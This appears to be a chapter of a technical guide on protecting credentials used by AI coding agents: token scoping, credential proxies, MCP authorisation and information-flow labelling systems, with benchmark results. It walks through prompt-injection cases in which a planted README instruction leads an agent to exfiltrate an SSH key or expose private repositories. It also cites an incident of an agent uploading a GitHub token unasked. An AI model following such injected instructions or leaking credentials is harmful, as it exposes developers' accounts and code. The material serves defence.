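The proxy keeps the credential out of the request the agent sends, but the service's reply goes back to the agent. Some services repeat parts of a request, including the login header, in their error messages, and the agent could read the credential there.

When Docker has added a custom secret to a request, it searches the reply for the secret and masks any match, including copies in several common encodings such as base64. If the reply is partial or uses an unsupported encoding, Docker can't check it properly and returns an error instead. Docker acknowledges that the filter is incomplete. It doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which carry continuous two-way traffic, and it would miss a secret that a service split across several fields.

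A reply can also contain a new credential, such as the token a service issues to an application when a user logs in through OAuth. Docker normally keeps this token on the host and gives the sandbox a placeholder, but a kit can use the `passthrough` setting to let the real token into the sandbox.

A filter that searches for one known secret also can't recognise a different one. If the developer masks an AWS key, the agent can't read the key, but it can use it to request every password the developer's account may read from AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores them. The passwords come back unmasked. The agent can also use a GitHub token to fetch a private repository with an old `.env` file in its history. In both cases, the agent obtains secrets that were never on the developer's machine, even though the credential itself hasn't leaked. To prevent this, the developer has to give the agent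 a credential that can't access those secrets.

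## Narrowing what a credential can do

In the earlier example, the README's author could make the developer's private repositories public because the GitHub token permitted it. GitHub would have refused the same request from a token with fewer permissions. When a program sends a request *r* with a credential *c*, a service can apply up to five limits:

| Limit | The service accepts the request only if | Example |
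|---|---|---|
| Actions | action(*r*) ∈ actions(*c*) | GitHub permissions, OAuth scopes |
| Resources | resource(*r*) ∈ resources(*c*) | A GitHub token for chosen repositories |
| Lifetime | time(*r*) < expiry(*c*) | Temporary AWS credentials |
| Recipient | service(*r*) ∈ recipients(*c*) | OAuth resource indicators |
| Holder | sender(*r*) proves possession of key(*c*) | DPoP |

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, and many of these tokens have no expiry date or named recipient. A token can't grant more rights than its owner has. Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions* explains that when the company's coding agent uses a person's token, the agent can do only what both the person's permissions and the app's scopes allow.

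### GitHub's classic and fine-grained tokens

GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token, classic tokens and the fine-grained tokens it introduced in 2022. Classic tokens have broad scopes and can last forever; the `repo` scope, for example, gives access to all data in every private repository the user can access (GitHub, 2022). For a fine-grained token, the user chooses one account or organisation, the repositories within it, and an access level for each of more than 50 permissions. A developer can create a token that can only read issues and public repositories.

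To open a pull request with its fix, the agent needs write access to "contents" and "pull requests" in one repository. Making that repository public requires a separate "administration" permission, and adding an SSH key to the developer's account requires another. If the agent's token grants only the access it needs for the pull request, an injected instruction to do either would fail.

GitHub also has a separate permission for editing workflow files, which list commands for GitHub's servers to run after a change. Those commands may have access to the project's secrets. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* includes a template for updating code and opening pull requests that grants the workflow permission, with a note to remove it if it isn't needed. *Authenticate with forges*, a guide for a local sandbox in which the agent can reach the token, recommends leaving that permission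 out unless the agent needs it. It also recommends limiting the token to one repository and setting it to expire in 7 to 30 days.

A narrow token helps only if the agent can't reach a broader one. When a developer logs in to `gh` through the browser, `gh` requests the `repo` scope. An agent that can use that login can access all the developer's repositories, even if the token in its environment is narrow.

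### Short-lived credentials

An expiry time limits the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed. Amazon's cloud, AWS, issues temporary credentials to a program that takes on a role, which is a named set of permissions. The credentials last an hour by default and can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours. The request can include a session policy, and the credentials then permit only what both the role and the policy allow. A developer can use this to narrow an existing role for one task without creating a new role.

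In the Nx attack, the malware used victims' GitHub logins as soon as it ran, so one-hour tokens would not have stopped the first uploads. But those tokens would have expired by the time the attackers began making private repositories public, about two days later.

Expiry gives much less protection if a thief can also copy what is used to get new credentials. Many applications keep a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. AWS's command-line tool, for example, caches sign-in tokens under `~/.aws/sso/cache`, so the sandbox has to block access to that folder too.

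### OAuth scopes and token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to an account. The user approves a list of scopes, such as `files:read`, and an authorisation server gives the application an access token for those scopes. The service defines the scopes, so a user can't grant read-only access if the service offers only full access.

A program can also trade one token for another under RFC 8693, an OAuth standard for token exchange. A harness could keep the developer's general token outside the sandbox and request a narrower one for each task. The main parts of such a request might be:

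```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=DEVELOPER_TOKEN
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
resource=https://issues.example.com
scope=issues:read
```

The authorisation server checks the developer's token and, if its rules allow it, returns a new token that can only read issues. The new token can also record that an agent is acting for the developer, which makes the service's logs easier to interpret. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the protection depends on the server's rules.

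### Tokens for one recipient

The `resource` line in that request is a resource indicator, defined in RFC 8707, which gives the address of the service the token is for. The authorisation server records that service as the token's audience, and other services should then reject the token.

Without an audience restriction, which limits a token to a named service, a malicious service could take a token that an agent had sent it and use it on another service that accepts it. A credential proxy's list of approved hosts keeps a token from reaching the wrong service, whereas an audience restriction makes the token useless if it gets there. The token's issuer and the service receiving it must both support the restriction, and Fett, Campbell and colleagues report in *RFC 9449* that many deployments have found audience restrictions too cumbersome.

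### Tokens tied to a key

RFC 9449 defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which makes a stolen token useless without a matching private key:

1. The application creates a key pair and signs its request for a token with the private key.
2. The authorisation server ties the token to the public key.
3. The application signs a new proof for each request it sends to the service.
4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the proof matches the token, the request and the public key.

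In simplified form, with private key *k*:

proof = sign(*k*, request type, address, time, unique number, hash of the token)

A thief who finds only the token in a log or session transcript can't produce the proof that DPoP requires. But DPoP adds little if the key is a readable file in the home directory, because a thief can copy it along with the token.

Even if nobody can copy the key, malicious code on the machine may be able to use it, as with `ssh-agent`. The code could also sign proofs dated in the future and send them off the machine with the token for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value it recently issued. Fett and colleagues treat misuse through the application itself as something DPoP cannot prevent.

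DPoP also needs the service's support. GitHub tells programs to send its tokens in an ordinary authorisation header, with no proof of a key.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the standard through which agents connect to MCP servers. Its current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026 and use several of these limits. An agent that needs to read and later change files on a remote server would go through these steps:

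1. The agent's MCP client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, such as `files:read`.
2. The client requests a token with that scope and gives the server's address as the resource. The user approves the request in a browser.
3. The server checks that the token names it as the intended recipient.
4. When the agent tries to change a file, the server refuses and names `files:write`.
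5. The client requests a new token with both scopes and tries again.

The agent starts with few permissions and receives more as the work requires them. The client is supposed to keep its earlier scopes each time it requests more, and the process includes no way to give one up, so a token can become broad over a long session. If the server doesn't name a scope when it first refuses a request, the client requests every scope the server lists. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns about this outcome when a server lists all its scopes, so the fallback is safe only if servers keep their lists short.

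The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token for that service. Suppose an MCP server works with the developer's GitHub account. The client's token limits what the client can ask the MCP server to do, but the server's own GitHub token may permit much more. A flaw in the server could expose those extra permissions.

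#### Servers without OAuth

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the OAuth rules don't apply to local servers that communicate through standard input and output. These servers are supposed to get their credentials from the environment, so on a personal machine the developer has to choose a narrow token for each one.

Many remote servers don't use OAuth either. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices:

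| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

MCP's scope rules can therefore apply to less than a third of these servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found OAuth even less often in a smaller sample, where 380 of the 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked it. Neither figure measures how much agents use these servers. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations, although one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

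Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account.

### A 40-repository token and a one-hour token

Suppose a developer can read and change 40 private repositories and has a classic token with the `repo` scope and no expiry date. The agent needs to work on only one of them, `parser`.

A personal access token can't be limited to an hour, because GitHub measures its lifetime in days. The developer can instead create a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, and install it on the repositories it may use. A program outside the sandbox signs in with the app's private key and requests an installation token:

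```json
{
  "repositories": ["parser"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

The token expires after an hour. If the request leaves out `repositories`, the token covers every repository where the developer installed the app, and if it leaves out `permissions`, the token gets all the app's permissions.

Now suppose a thief copies the token just after its creation, and the developer notices 30 days later:

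| | Classic token | Installation token |
|---|---|---|
| Private repositories the thief can read | 40 | 1 |
| Private repositories whose code the thief can change | 40 | 1 |
| Can make a repository public or add collaborators | Yes | No |
| Time available to the thief | 720 hours | 1 hour |
| Repositories × hours | 28,800 | 1 |

The ratio of 28,800 to 1 overstates the difference for existing code. A thief with a script could copy all 40 repositories in well under an hour, so the difference is closer to 40 to 1. The longer lifetime matters more for code written later and for malicious changes, because it gives the thief a month to choose a moment when a back door might go unnoticed.

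GitHub removes personal tokens that nobody has used for a year, but a thief can presumably prevent this by using the token. If the developer revokes a stolen classic token, GitHub deletes any deploy key (an SSH key for a single repository) that the thief created with it, but the developer has to remove any collaborators the thief added.

The one-hour limit works only if the agent can't access the app's private key, since a thief with the key could keep requesting tokens. An agent that works overnight needs a program outside the sandbox to supply a new token every hour. Malicious code still running inside the sandbox could use each new token as it arrives.

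A developer who doesn't want to set up an app can use a fine-grained token for `parser` that expires after seven days. The maximum by the same measure is then 168, still far below 28,800.

### Limits outside the credential

A service or harness can also restrict what an agent does with a broad credential. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, `git push` in a Claude Code cloud session works only on the session's current working branch. The main branch then stays unchanged until someone merges the agent's work.

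Anthropic's newer documentation no longer includes this limit, so developers who need it should rely on GitHub's branch rules, which also apply to pushes from other tools. Even with those rules, a push to the agent's branch can start an existing workflow. If that workflow runs the project's test script with access to a secret, the agent can get the secret by editing the script.

#### Secrets available only during setup

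OpenAI's Codex cloud removes secrets after setup, before the agent starts. An injected instruction then can't make the agent use or print a credential that only the setup script needed, such as one for downloading a company's private library.

A malicious package can still steal the secret during setup, and a setup script that writes the secret into a settings file could leave a copy for the agent to find.

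Some projects need secrets whenever their code runs. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user describes Python code that needs API keys to call several language models. Codex's ordinary environment variables would provide the keys but also let the agent read them. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent limits secrets by project instead. According to GitHub, an administrator can make a secret available to one repository or across an organisation, and the agent's scripts and tools can use it as they run.

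### Custody and scope

A vault or proxy controls who holds a credential, which is a matter of custody. Scope controls what the credential permits. With the two GitHub tokens from the comparison, an attacker who controls the agent would gain the following:

| | Classic token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can read the token | 40 repositories, from any computer, until someone revokes it | One repository, from any computer, for up to an hour |
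| Proxy holds the token | 40 repositories, through the sandbox while it runs | One repository, through the sandbox while it runs |

The ratings by Kenney and colleagues, who tested the Corvic vault, reflect the same distinction. They scored eight threats with and without a vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the threats show how much the effect varies:

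| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The vault lowers the last score only from 20 to 15, equivalent to a one-point drop in one of its two ratings. A token that can write to a service can still do so when it is stored in a vault. Kenney and colleagues recommend using separate credentials for reading and writing, and having a system outside the model check each action.

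The researchers assigned these scores by judgement, not measurement. The paper says prompt injection is one of the two threats that changed least, although its score fell by more than half. The scores are more useful for showing which threats remain than for estimating how much a vault reduces risk.

OpenAI limits what an agent can do with a key it can read. Developers who run an agent's commands in their own environment give an environment key to the program that runs the commands. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read this key, but the key can only connect environments to OpenAI's service. The developer's main API key, which can do more, stays outside the environment.

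### Tasks whose permissions are hard to predict

Nobody can list everything an agent will need before it starts. For a similar reason, the Model Context Protocol lets clients request every scope when a server doesn't name one. A general-purpose client usually doesn't know what each scope is for.

However, some limits are easier to predict than others. The developer may not know which files a fix will involve, but usually knows which repository it belongs in and can guess whether it will take an hour or a week. The choices of repository and duration account for the whole difference between 28,800 and 1 in the comparison.

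When permissions are harder to predict, the developer can start with few and add more after a refusal. MCP does this by requesting additional scopes. NVIDIA's OpenShell logs the type and address of each blocked request, so the user can permit that request without opening the whole service. If refusals were frequent, users would go back to approving prompts without reading them, so this approach works best when the initial permissions cover routine work.

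### Services with coarse permissions

Even a fine-grained permission can cover more than a task needs. GitHub's "contents" permission applies to a whole repository, so a token that lets an agent fix one test also lets it change the login code. Branch rules and human review have to stop unwanted changes that the token allows.

Some tasks don't work with fine-grained tokens. GitHub says users can't use them to contribute to public repositories where they aren't members, or to repositories where they are outside collaborators. People who contribute to other people's open-source projects may therefore need a classic token, which covers everything they can access. To avoid this, a developer can give the agent a fine-grained token for their own copy of the project, have the agent push its changes there, and open the pull request by hand.

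### SSH keys and browser sessions

An SSH key on a developer's GitHub account has no scopes and works for every repository the developer can reach over SSH. A deploy key is a better choice for an agent because it works for only one repository and can be read-only. A deploy key doesn't expire, so the developer has to remember to delete it.

A developer who controls the server can restrict each key to one command and give it an expiry date in the file that lists accepted keys. The command `ssh-add -t 3600` is weaker because it only makes `ssh-agent` drop the key after an hour, and the server will still accept the key from anyone who has copied the key file.

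Browser sessions are harder to narrow. A session cookie usually grants all the account's rights, because the website issues it to a person who expects to use the whole site. If an agent has to use a website, the developer can create a second account with fewer rights and log in to it from a separate browser profile. Many personal services, such as banks and email providers, offer no suitable second account. For those, the developer has to keep the agent out of any browser profile that is logged in to the service.

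### Permissions that are harmful together

An agent that answers questions in a public repository about code in a private one needs permission to read the private code and to post public comments. An attacker could inject an instruction to copy the private code into a comment, and the agent's permissions would allow both the read and the post. GitHub checks each request separately and has no record of where the comment's text came from.

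## Tracking secret and untrusted data as the agent works

A sandbox on the developer's own machine also has no record of where the data in a request came from. When a command contacts a website, a fixed sandbox checks only whether the site is on a list. Kim and colleagues point out that fetching a page from a public site is usually harmless unless the address contains confidential data. The sandbox either allows both kinds of request to a site or blocks both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this kind of access control to a gate, because it can only allow or deny an agent's use of a resource.

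Information-flow control labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before an action takes effect. It can then allow a web request from an agent that has read only public documentation and block the same request from one that has read the SSH key.

### Labels and how they combine

A label has separate parts for confidentiality and integrity, like the levels in the Bell–LaPadula and Biba models. In the simplest version, each part has two values:

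- **Confidentiality:** L (public) or H (secret), with L ⊑ H.
- **Integrity:** T (trusted) or U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U.

The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from the left value to the right one. Public data may go into a secret file, and trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data. The value on the right is always more restrictive, so "untrusted" ranks above "trusted", the reverse of Biba's order.

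When an agent combines data, the result gets the join of the labels, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that covers all the inputs:

L ⊔ H = H  T ⊔ U = U  (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

If an agent summarises a trusted secret file together with an untrusted public web page, the summary is both secret and untrusted. In this field, a lattice is an ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join.

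Two values can't express that one colleague may read a file and another may not. A richer lattice uses the set of permitted readers as the confidentiality label, and its join is the intersection of the sets. Suppose the developer, Priya and Sam may read some design notes, and the developer, Sam and Lee may read a bug report. The readers of a summary of both are:

{developer, Priya, Sam} ∩ {developer, Sam, Lee} = {developer, Sam}

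Priya can't see the summary because it might reveal the bug report, and Lee can't because it might reveal the notes. Anyone may read public data. Each new source can shrink the set of allowed readers but never enlarge it.

### Two rules for using the labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out two rules that later systems have reused:

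- **Trusted action.** An agent may take a consequential action only if its decision to do so rests entirely on trusted data.
- **Permitted flow.** An agent may send data only if every recipient is one of the data's permitted readers.

The trusted-action rule prevents instructions in the library's README from steering the agent. The permitted-flow rule doesn't prevent this, but it limits the harm because a manipulated agent still can't send a secret to a stranger.

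A system can require both rules or accept either one. The choice matters when an agent wants to send data to a public website:

| What the request depends on | Both rules required | Either rule sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public data (T, L) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trusted, secret data (T, H) | Blocked | Allowed |
| Untrusted, public data (U, L) | Blocked | Allowed |
| Untrusted, secret data (U, H) | Blocked | Blocked |

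The agent can do much more ordinary work if each action has to satisfy only one of the two rules. An agent that has read an untrusted web page can still search for an error message, because it has no secret to leak. An agent with access to a private file can send it when the user asks, as long as no outsider influenced the request. Researchers call this second case robust declassification, meaning that secrets can leave but an attacker can't cause their release.

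The system's weakness is treating every release in a trusted context as intentional. In one incident Anthropic recorded, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token with no attacker involved. If the agent had read only trusted data, the either-rule policy would have allowed the upload. Requiring permitted flow for every request would have caught it, but would also lead to more approval prompts.

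### FIDES and hidden tool results

Costa and colleagues built these rules into FIDES, a planner for agents. A planner is the part of the harness that decides what to send to the model and which tool calls to run. In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email in the message list makes every later decision untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading the contents. If the agent needs information from the email, a second model with no tools reads the variable and returns an answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy can let it influence an action while blocking free text from doing so.

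On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, FIDES stopped every attack. With OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner under the same rules. The guarantee covers data that the agent passes along, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues judged that closing this gap would be too restrictive, since it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret.

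FIDES also relies on knowing what each tool does. A messaging tool sends a message to a named person, but a shell command such as `npm test` can open thousands of files and run any code it finds in them.

### Flowsh

Kim and colleagues designed Flowsh, a shell for agents, to observe what a command does instead of predicting it. It handles each command in five steps:

1. **Start.** The command receives a label covering everything the model has seen so far. It runs in a Bubblewrap sandbox without the developer's environment variables, so the GitHub token doesn't reach it.
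2. **File reads.** A monitor in the Linux kernel records every file that the command or its child processes open. Flowsh joins each file's label to the command's label.
3. **Network requests.** All traffic passes through a proxy that decrypts it. Before forwarding a request, Flowsh checks whether data with the command's current label may go to that site. If not, the proxy returns an error and the command continues. If so, the site's label also joins the command's label, because the reply may influence what happens next.
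4. **File changes.** The command writes to a temporary layer over the real files. When it finishes, Flowsh checks the changes and either applies them or asks the user to approve or reject them all together.
5. **Storage.** Flowsh saves the command's final label with each changed file and attaches it to the output that goes back to the model.

In symbols:

label(command) = label(context) ⊔ labels of opened files ⊔ labels of contacted sites

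Flowsh checks requests and file changes at different times because it can discard a change but can't take back a request. It treats even a request to read a page as sending data.

In step 5, an agent copies the SSH key into a new project file, a leak that ordinary sandboxes miss. Under Flowsh, the copy keeps the key's label and restrictions. Linux stores the label in the file's extended attributes, small fields kept alongside its contents, so it survives a restart and a new conversation. Commands inside the sandbox can't change the label.

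#### The failing test with labels

Suppose the developer's project is private and Priya also works on it. The developer has labelled the project trusted, the library's README untrusted and public, and the system's programs and libraries trusted and public. Nobody has labelled the SSH key, so it gets the default from Kim and colleagues' configuration, which is untrusted and readable only by the user. The agent's label then changes as follows:

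| What the agent does | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the developer's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Opens the failing test | Trusted | Developer, Priya |
| Reads the README with the planted instruction | Untrusted | Developer, Priya |
| Prints the SSH key | Untrusted | Developer |
| Tries to send the key to the README's address | Untrusted | Developer |

The last request breaks both rules. An outsider's text influenced the decision, and the address in the README isn't a permitted reader. The proxy blocks the request, and the agent can continue fixing the test.

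The default label would also protect the forgotten key in `~/.keys/devbox`, even though nobody listed it. Unlike a read block, the label leaves the file available to tools that need it. But the printed key still goes to the model's maker, because Kim and colleagues assume an attacker can't see the agent's exchanges with the model. Flowsh also can't track code that the agent adds to a test script and the developer later runs in an ordinary terminal.

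A wrong label can make the protection fail. Kim and colleagues' test configuration treats data from package registries as trusted, so a README installed from a registry would be trusted even if it contained a planted instruction. If the developer had also labelled the SSH key as trusted, the whole context would be trusted and the either-rule policy would allow the key to be sent out. With the default label on the key, Flowsh would block the request, but only because the key itself counts as untrusted.

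### How Flowsh performed

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on Terminal-Bench and on 17 knowledge-work tasks of their own, such as scheduling meetings from emails and fixing GitHub issues. They also built 19 attacks, 11 meant to overwrite files that run code later and 8 meant to send out private data. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and attempted each task three times.

The researchers compared Flowsh with four alternatives. Three were the sandboxes from the Terminal-Bench results described earlier: a lax one that allowed everything, a standard one modelled on Claude Code's, and a strict one. The fourth, "naive" information-flow control, tracked labels in the agent but treated all shell output as secret and untrusted.

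In the first setting, an ideal approver accepted every harmless action and rejected every attack:

| System | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Naive label tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
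| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Per completed task, the lax sandbox prompted for approval 5.8 times as often as Flowsh on knowledge tasks and 22.5 times as often on Terminal-Bench. Flowsh's completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively.

These ratios depend on how the researchers counted approvals. They required the lax and standard sandboxes to request approval before every shell command, even read-only ones, because neither sandbox could guarantee that a command was safe. Claude Code's real sandbox can approve such commands automatically, so its users would see far fewer prompts than the table shows but would have less protection against leaks. Terminal-Bench also suits Flowsh because the researchers labelled its task files trusted and public, which left few secrets to protect.

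Few testers in Anthropic's study refused a clearly dangerous command, so assuming an ideal approver overstates how well any system that relies on approvals protects people. Flowsh might help people do better, since in 39 of 45 attack runs its first approval request was for the attack itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the information Flowsh provides improves people's decisions.

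In the second setting, nobody was available to approve anything. The researchers also assumed that the attacker took complete control of the model's output once the planted text reached it, so the results don't depend on the model resisting the instruction:

| System, with no approvals | Knowledge tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
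| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Naive label tracking | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh completed the most tasks of the three systems that stopped every attack. The standard sandbox completed more but let one of the attacks through in all three runs. On Terminal-Bench, Flowsh completed nearly as many tasks as the standard sandbox (61.8% versus 64.8%).

On knowledge tasks, Flowsh failed only when the task mixed untrusted and secret data. Without approvals, it completed 6 of 27 runs of these mixed tasks and all 24 runs of the others. Among harmless knowledge tasks, it also requested approval only on the mixed ones.

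#### Costs and missing features

In Flowsh's speed tests, a shell command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer. Flowsh ends every process when its command finishes, so the agent can't leave a test server running in the background. This restriction caused 21 of Flowsh's 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs in the setting with approvals. The prototype runs on Ubuntu and uses features specific to Linux, so a Mac version would need different ways to watch files and hold back changes.

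Flowsh also gives one label to a whole command. If a script writes a harmless log and then opens a secret file, Flowsh labels the log secret too.

### Label creep

That log is a small case of label creep, which *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) defines as the spread of a sensitive label to everything that sensitive data helps to produce. In the failing-test example, the agent could download a library before it read the README, but the same download would need approval afterwards, because the context would be untrusted and the registry isn't a permitted reader of the project.

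Language models make the problem worse because they process all their input together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a system currently has to assume every input affected the output. In theory, the system could identify which messages influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone, but this adds work and depends on identifying them correctly.

#### Separating the work between agents

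Gregory and colleagues simulated teams of agents, without a language model, to see how much a better arrangement could limit label creep. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, spread the calls across the agents and measured the share that took place under a secret label.

Labels spread least when agents could message each other directly, because no agent had to pass along data it didn't need. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents lowered it. But labels spread even when the team had only the links its task required, so the researchers concluded that some data must eventually lose its restrictions.

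The simulation counts every call under a secret label as a loss, even if a real policy would have allowed it, so it doesn't show how many tasks would fail. A single developer can still follow the advice about separation by running the agent that reads private files in a different session from the one that browses the web, provided the two don't share files or notes.

#### Planning around the labels

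*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and rules. The resulting system, Prudentia, can then choose steps that keep its context trusted. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which marks it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

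On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human interventions across all the tasks it completed, against 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Endorsement saves time but makes a mistake more harmful, because an instruction planted in an endorsed email becomes trusted along with the rest of the email.

#### Fixing the plan in advance

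SPA, a system by Girrens and Wang, has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break the rules. The model never sees the tools' results, so an instruction planted in them can't change the plan. SPA stores the results with their labels for later requests and shows the model only descriptions of the results.

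The checker also covers some of the indirect leaks that FIDES allows. If a plan includes "send a message if the file contains a password", whether the message goes out reveals something about the file. SPA therefore applies the file's label to every step that depends on the condition.

On AgentDojo, the label check reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to 0.0% but lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several linked requests, successful attacks fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Fixing the plan had already stopped almost every attack in this test, so the label check added little measurable protection. However, the test did not thoroughly cover attacks in which harmful data stays in storage until a later request, one of the main dangers SPA was designed to prevent.

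Most of the lost tasks involved using outside data in an important action, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, setting different requirements for each part of a tool call, and endorsing data after a specific check. These changes might allow some of those payments to go through. Even so, a plan written in advance suits a known routine better than debugging, where the next step depends on the last error message.

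### Assigning the labels

Someone has to decide what is secret and whom to trust. In SPA, the person who deploys the agent sets the rules for every tool, and a mistake in those rules can block safe work or allow a leak. Kim and colleagues labeled files by hand to fit each knowledge task, so their results show how Flowsh performs when the labels are right.

Flowsh's defaults reduce this work for local files but are less helpful for websites. Flowsh gives each site a single label, and the test configuration marks replies from most sites as untrusted and public. If an agent downloaded a private repository from GitHub, Flowsh would mark the code as public and could let the agent post it in a public comment. Labelling all of GitHub as private would prevent that, but it would also restrict every open-source library the agent downloaded. Kim and colleagues suggest using the credential in a request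 to judge whether the reply is private.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which takes labels from existing records, such as an email's sender or a document's list of permitted readers. This works well for office data, but a developer's home directory provides less of this information, because ordinary file permissions show which accounts can open a file but not whether its contents may leave the machine.

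### Releasing secret data on purpose

Some tasks require an agent to share private data. Suppose the developer wants to post the failing test's log in a public bug report. The log has the project's label, so only the developer and Priya may read it. Declassification is a deliberate exception that allows such data to be shared.

Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Instead, the user must approve each action that sends private data. Flowsh's approvals are similarly narrow, each covering one label and destination for a single command. If the command also opened the SSH key, its label would change and the approval would no longer apply. But the command could still send a different project file, because that file has the same label as the log.

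*Agent libOS* (2026) allows each release only once and ties it to the exact content, the sender, the destination and the versions of the source data. The developer would know exactly what was leaving but would have to approve the log again after any edit. The system can't control what a recipient does with the data.

FlowSeal reduces the number of approvals by giving some decisions to a separate model. The model receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and outputs "safe" or "blocked". In simulations where an attacker tried to talk an agent into revealing private information, FlowSeal limited leaks to 0–3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

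Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless this model wrongly outputs "safe". Their threat model excludes prompt injection, so the results don't show whether the model would detect a key that a hijacked agent had disguised in a message. Checking an SSH key this way would also give the key to another model. The developer can avoid both problems by blocking every release of the private key, since logging in to a server requires only a signature made with the key.
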